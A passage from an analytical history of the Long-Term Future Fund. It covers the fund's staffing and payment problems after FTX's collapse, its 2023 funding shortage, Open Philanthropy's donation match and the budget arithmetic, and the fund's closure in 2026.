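The collapse also left some managers with less time for the fund. Bergal wrote that at least one manager was "overwhelmingly busy" with the aftermath of FTX. She did not say who, but it may have been Rebecca Kagan, who sat on the board of Effective Ventures. Kagan left the LTFF because the board's work after the collapse took too much of her time.

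Other departures had little to do with FTX. Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger also left during Bergal's three years at the fund, generally to concentrate on their main jobs. Turnover was especially disruptive because Bergal reviewed most decisions herself. The time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to the evaluator's experience at the fund, so an evaluator with half the experience would take up about twice as much of her time. Each time a new manager replaced an experienced one, Bergal had more work, and her reviews were already delaying decisions.

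The best evidence that the fund got worse after FTX fell is Bergal's judgement that it had been especially unreliable in the eight months since. She changed the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadlines and to encourage anyone in a hurry to apply elsewhere too. The published response times do not show how much worse the fund became. The 29-day median covers a period that began ten months before the collapse, and the 54-day mean, which Bergal warned was very unstable, covers the fund's whole history. Because the periods differ, comparing the two figures does not measure a slowdown, though a mean that high suggests that a minority of applicants waited for months.

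Kagan chose not to return when the board's work eased. She had come to doubt a system that moved money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision, and FTX had strengthened that doubt. She also said that managers short of time had relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of applicants. Her complaint that they favoured people they knew is hard to test, because the fund has not published approval rates for known and unknown applicants. But it is plausible that busy managers would do this, and heavier workloads after the collapse would have strengthened the tendency.

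Joel Becker, who had run admissions for a competitive programme, suggested a way to hire the less experienced managers Kagan wanted without adding to Bergal's work. Junior evaluators would learn to spot possible harms and rate each application for them, and a senior manager would check only the grants above some level of risk. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, was wary because a junior evaluator might not recognise the applications that needed checking. Quite a few grants that looked borderline to some managers looked harmful to others, particularly the more experienced ones. The fund's experiments with weaker candidates had made him less willing to hire people who only just met its standard, but more interested in creating junior posts with proper management.

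Bergal also considered a full-time chair, a return to fixed rounds, and turning the fund into a group of independent regrantors. She planned to spend her remaining months as chair on hiring and left any larger change to her successor. In 2026 EA Funds closed the LTFF and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which launched with a full-time head and plans for a second full-time grantmaker.

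### Late payments and the claim on Effective Ventures

Some people with approved grants from EA Funds also had to wait for their money in late 2022. The clearest reports concern the EA Infrastructure Fund. In *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking*, a public question from 6 December 2022, a representative of High Impact Engineers wrote that the fund had approved the group's grant in September. About three weeks before the question appeared, the group learned that Effective Ventures had paused grantmaking and payments. The group had since signed a grant agreement but was still waiting for the money.

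Parikh replied that EA Funds was still paying grants and deciding on applications, but more slowly than usual, and that large grants were the slowest. He offered to help anyone who needed a decision within two weeks, and referred people hurt by the collapse to Open Philanthropy's programme. His reply covered EA Funds as a whole, so it presumably applied to the LTFF. The LTFF's list of grants also suggests a slowdown.

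| Month of decision | LTFF grants listed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 19 | $0.73M |
| October 2022 | 17 | $0.79M |
| November 2022 | 19 | $0.49M |
| December 2022 | 3 | $0.26M |
| January 2023 | 13 | $0.34M |
| February 2023 | 17 | $0.38M |
| March 2023 | 29 | $1.19M |
| April 2023 | 16 | $0.55M |

The LTFF seems to have almost stopped making decisions for a month and then recovered by spring. The list shows three grants in December, compared with 15 to 19 in each of the previous five months, and the 29 in March look like the fund catching up. Holidays may explain part of the December drop, and the list leaves out grants that recipients asked to keep private.

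The more serious worry was that FTX's creditors might take money that donors had meant for the LTFF. Effective Ventures, which held EA Funds' money, had received millions of dollars from FTX. One commenter on the December question described how this could happen. FTX might have been insolvent since 2018, which would expose every gift since then. The usual legal protection for charitable gifts might not apply, because it covers gifts from people, not companies. The creditors' claim might exceed Effective Ventures' own unrestricted money. Creditors could then reach the funds' balances too, if Effective Ventures had not legally separated them from its other money. The commenter had no inside information and called this a worst case, but found it plausible enough to stop giving through Effective Ventures that year, since donors could easily give elsewhere or wait.

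Donations to the LTFF turned out to be safe, but its donors had to wait about a year to find out. Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* puts the final payment to the FTX estate at $26,786,503, exactly what its two charities had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4.3 million of this, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024), which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. All of the money came either from FTX itself or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported this use of their gifts. Effective Ventures then decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, partly because the episode had shown the danger of keeping so many within the same legal structure.

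## Why was the LTFF short of money by mid-2023?

While donors waited to learn whether FTX's creditors could claim the LTFF's money, the fund nearly ran out. On 3 July 2023 it had $992,870.53 in reserves, enough for about one more month at its pace from March to May, when it made about $1 million of grants a month. One donor questioned whether the fund was short of money, since it seemed to have about $2 million in the bank. Linchuan Zhang replied in August that the balance was $1.8 million, but that the managers had already promised some of it to grantees.

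The managers put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the bar on hold, and by August they had raised the bar from 2.5 to 2.9. These were probably the same decision, since Zhang described in that September's question-and-answer session how the fund held grants between the old bar and the new one while it waited for money or looked for another funder. If the held grants were of average size, the hold cut spending to about $600,000 a month. But Caleb Parikh, in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), expected only $360,000 a month in income, so the reserves would still have run out in about four months.

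The fund did not tell all the affected applicants about the hold. One person who read about it suspected that their own application was on hold, and had just spoken to another applicant who knew nothing about it. Another person had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over the next four months and received no reply. A representative of the fund apologised and said that an email explaining the situation should have just arrived.

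### More good applications

Applications had risen to 90 a month in early 2023, and the managers thought they were also unusually good. Without the 28% of grants that fell below the new bar, the LTFF would have spent about $0.60 million a month in 2022 instead of $0.83 million. Based on Parikh's ranking of applications from early 2023, a bar of 2.5 would have cost about $0.83 million a month, and the fund actually spent about $1 million a month that spring. More and better applications therefore added roughly $0.2 million to $0.4 million a month. The lower figure is probably safer, because the spring total included decisions delayed from the winter.

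Many of the strongest applications came from recent SERI MATS graduates. Zhang and Parikh quoted several managers on this in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023), an appeal to donors published on 29 August. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who worked on safety standards at ARC Evals, had reviewed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund was on course to pay for. Chan thought the fund could use another $2–3 million.

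### Falling donations

Based on recent months, Parikh estimated that individuals would give the LTFF about $120,000 a month without a special appeal. On 2 August he attributed part of the decline in donations to the poor performance of cryptocurrency and technology shares over the previous year. Four weeks later, Zhang and Parikh gave FTX more weight. They thought falling share prices were a partial cause, but that much of the decline was due to FTX's collapse and to the funding gaps it had left at other longtermist organisations, which were now competing for the same donors.

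These explanations are plausible, but the managers called them guesses and did not publish a survey of donors or a breakdown of who had stopped giving. Parikh also admitted that he had spent little time on donors, and estimated that EA Funds put about 100 times as much effort into evaluating grants as into raising money. This helps to explain why the fund had so few other donors to turn to when donations fell, but not why they fell, since it had presumably been true in better years too.

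Some donors had doubts about the fund's work. One person wrote that they would have sent the LTFF $300,000–400,000 that day if they had not suspected that AI safety funding really served to advance AI capabilities. That was about half of what the fund expected from all its donors in six months. Several managers answered the objection but could not offer strong assurances that the fund's work did no harm.

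### Open Philanthropy replaces its grants with a match

In August 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped giving the LTFF fixed grants and offered to match other people's donations instead. For six months it would add $2 for every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million each for the LTFF and the EAIF. To avoid making the funds more dependent on existing major donors, it would not match donations from anyone who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million a year.

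The organisations had other links besides Bergal's two jobs. Max Daniel, who chaired the EAIF, also worked at Open Philanthropy, where Claire Zabel supervised both him and Bergal. Zabel also sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity and met Parikh regularly to advise him on EA Funds. Parikh had found that some fund managers gave Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than either he or Open Philanthropy's own evaluator thought necessary. He hoped separation would make the managers more independent and small projects less afraid to disagree with the field's largest funder. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reduce the risk that one organisation's mistakes would damage the other's reputation. Daniel stepped down on 2 August, and Bergal planned to follow in October.

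Parikh wrote that he and Open Philanthropy had both become more interested in having an independent grantmaker since the Future Fund closed, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had approached him with proposals earlier in 2023. Without the Future Fund, small projects relied more on Open Philanthropy, and a fund chaired by one of its employees offered them less of an alternative. But Bergal had worked at both organisations since April 2021, so the collapse of FTX only made an existing problem more pressing.

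Michael St Jules, commenting on the August appeal, suggested a less flattering explanation. Open Philanthropy had raised its own bar, and it might have decided that the LTFF no longer met it and offered the match as a generous way to end its support. Zabel's account is consistent with this. She wrote that the LTFF had reasonable processes and had often supported valuable projects that Open Philanthropy had not come across, but that the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement and that Open Philanthropy wanted to conserve money for "the projects that seem best to us".

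The change may have cost the LTFF less money than it seems. According to the August appeal, the LTFF received $7.4 million in donations in 2022, 40% of it from Open Philanthropy. The fund's grant report from the same month put that share at about 45%. Open Philanthropy therefore gave between $3.0 million and $3.3 million that year, and other donors gave the remaining $4.1 million to $4.4 million.

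| Per month | 2022 | Forecast for August 2023 to January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made, or wanted at a bar of 2.5 | $0.83M | $1.00M |
| From Open Philanthropy | $0.25–0.28M | $0.24M |
| From everyone else | $0.34–0.37M | $0.12M |
| Shortfall | $0.22M | $0.64M |

The monthly shortfall grew by $0.42 million. More than half of the increase came from lower giving by donors other than Open Philanthropy, and most of the rest came from higher spending. Open Philanthropy's expected contribution hardly changed. The drop in other giving may be partly due to the loss of a single donor, because the 2022 figure could include the $1.4 million that Jaan Tallinn had agreed to give at the end of 2021. Excluding that money, the other donors gave about twice as much in 2022 as Parikh expected them to give in late 2023.

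The LTFF had also spent about $2.6 million more than it received in 2022, covering the difference with money it had raised earlier. By July 2023 little of that money was left. A fixed grant would at least have let the managers commit money before donations arrived, but the match paid out only after other people gave.

### How much the fund needed

In their August appeal, Zhang and Parikh budgeted $6.2 million for the next six months. Grants at the 2.5 bar would cost $6 million, or $1 million a month. The other $200,000 was for the LTFF's share of EA Funds' running costs, which Open Philanthropy had previously paid in full.

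The LTFF expected $0.7 million from donors, and Open Philanthropy would add $1.4 million. That total of $2.1 million left a gap of $4.1 million.

If the match had no limit, donors could close this gap by giving a third of the money, about $1.37 million. But Open Philanthropy had capped its match at $3.5 million, and would have only $2.1 million left after matching the expected donations. The next $1.05 million from donors would use that up, bringing in $3.15 million altogether. Donors would have to cover the remaining $0.95 million without a match, so they needed to give an extra $2 million in total.

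Parikh had asked for much less on 2 August. He calculated that an extra $1.27 million from donors would be enough, but he overlooked the cap on matching. With the $0.72 million he already expected, donors would have given $1.99 million. Matching that in full would have taken $3.98 million, which is $0.48 million more than Open Philanthropy had offered. To reach $6 million under the cap, donors would have needed to give an extra $1.78 million. The later figure of $2 million is higher mostly because it includes the new charge for running costs.

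The later request also depended heavily on how much the fund wanted to spend. Less than three weeks earlier, in the Long-Term Future Fund's post on marginal grants, Zhang and Parikh had estimated that funding grants at the same bar of 2.5 would cost $5 million over six months. With that figure and the same running costs, donors would have needed to give only about $1.03 million more. That would have nearly used up Open Philanthropy's match, so donors would have had to cover almost all of the next $1 million in grants themselves.

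### What a higher bar excluded

Zhang and Parikh invented typical grants, based on real applications, to show donors what their money would buy at several levels of funding. Each level in the table also includes all the grants listed above it.

| Money for six months | Funding bar | Fictional grants that this level would add |
|---|---|---|
| $1M | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine-learning PhD to spend a year on a new way of understanding how AI models work; $7,500 to help a physics student move into AI safety |
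| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a gifted master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests; $15,000 to translate a series of essays on AI into Spanish |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer scientist to try a new research area after an earlier training grant produced little; $10,000 for a workshop on project management |

In August the fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm pledges, so without more donations it could pay for only the first level. Its bar of 2.9 lay between the first two levels.

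The grants at the $7.5 million level look weaker. Few donors would object if the fund turned down a management workshop or waited for better evidence about someone whose last grant had achieved little. The first two levels are harder to tell apart. The master's graduate had a senior collaborator and a clear project, while another grant at the $1 million level would have paid a former research manager $32,000 to recover from a repetitive strain injury and explore independent research. Zhang and Parikh warned that the ranking probably did not match any one manager's views, but it suggests that when the fund raised the bar above 2.5, it turned down projects about as good as some it would still support.

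Open Philanthropy was unlikely to fund many of the applicants the LTFF could not fund. Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy. At the time, Open Philanthropy had no open application process for technical AI safety research, and only one person there made such grants full-time.

### The case for giving, and the doubts

Oliver Habryka thought that the next $1.3 million for the LTFF, or about $430,000 before matching, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. He advised people to give immediately rather than in December, because he expected larger donors to arrive by then and many of the SERI MATS researchers needed an answer sooner.

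He was unsure about the fund's future, though, and had not been raising money for it publicly. He was also unsure whether it could use more than about $2 million well, since it had few staff and was already slow to answer applicants. He therefore made a much stronger case for funding the best grants in the queue than for the full $6.2 million budget.

Parikh guessed, from what he described as mostly gut impressions, that $100 in August was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later, or $350 six months later, after the match had ended. Most of the $350 reflects the match, which turned $100 into $300. The rest implies a premium of only about 17% for giving six months earlier, compared with 40% for giving three months earlier. Parikh may have expected the shortage to ease over the winter. One reader, Tyler Maule, found the estimate implausible because most grants paid a salary over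 6 to 12 months, so the fund could pay half now and the rest when larger donors arrived, or borrow against the money it expected. Zhang replied that the fund could borrow, but only against firm promises.

The match was worth less than its face value to donors who also liked Open Philanthropy's other grants. Zabel wrote that the money would otherwise have gone to those grants, so the match moved money within the field without adding any. Zhang calculated that if a donor thinks a dollar spent by Open Philanthropy does 90% as much good as a dollar spent by the LTFF, moving $2 from one to the other gains 20 cents' worth of good. The donor's $1 then does as much good as $1.20 would without the match. If the donor's figure is 10%, the same $1 does as much good as $2.80.

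A long-time donor raised a more basic objection in a comment on EA Funds' announcement of the separation, describing the LTFF and the EAIF as a "slush fund" from which Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures gave money to their friends. The donor later conceded that this impression might be out of date, or might fit the EAIF better than the LTFF. But they knew something about how diseases spread through the air, and had been stunned by how little expertise effective altruists had in the subject. They thought funders should have looked for the leading experts rather than people who shared their values.

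Zhang pointed the donor to the fund's latest grant report and asked for examples of bad grants or wrongly rejected applicants. The donor did not want to dispute individual grants in public, so the exchange settled little. The charge that the LTFF was Open Philanthropy's slush fund is weak, because most of its money came from elsewhere and Open Philanthropy put few restrictions on its grants. The complaint about insiders is stronger, because it matches Rebecca Kagan's criticism from inside the fund, and the fund acknowledged in its appeal that it had no technical expert in biosecurity. Separating from Open Philanthropy would change who paid for the grants and who chaired the fund, but the managers would still know the same people.

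### How the shortage ended

By 13 September the appeal had brought the LTFF about $1.1 million in donations and firm pledges, which the match raised to $3.3 million. This would pay for about $550,000 of grants a month, enough for everything at the $1 million level and about half of what the $5 million level would add. Zhang no longer considered the fund severely short of money, although it was still $450,000 a month below its target.

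Donors had used up the match by 21 December, so they must have given at least $1.75 million, which the match raised to $5.25 million. That total was less than the $6.2 million budget but would cover the earlier estimate of $5 million for grants, plus running costs. The EAIF had attracted only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match by the same date.

Even so, the LTFF made fewer grants. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported that the managers recommended $6.29 million in grants over those 11 months, or about $570,000 a month. They approved 19.3% of all applications, compared with the 37.4% that Bergal and colleagues reported for the previous 16 months. The funding bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early-2023 level by spring 2024.

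In mid-2025, EA Funds left Effective Ventures and rejoined its former parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The LTFF's later budgets appear to have been small. In August 2026, EA Funds put the LTFF's lifetime grants at just under $35 million, and the LTFF had paid out about $25 million of that by March 2024. This leaves at most about $10 million for the next 28 months, or about $350,000 a month. The fund still had about $3.7 million when its managers closed it that August. They set aside three-quarters of this for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and the rest for the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh wrote in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they could spend the money without significantly lowering their bar for grants.
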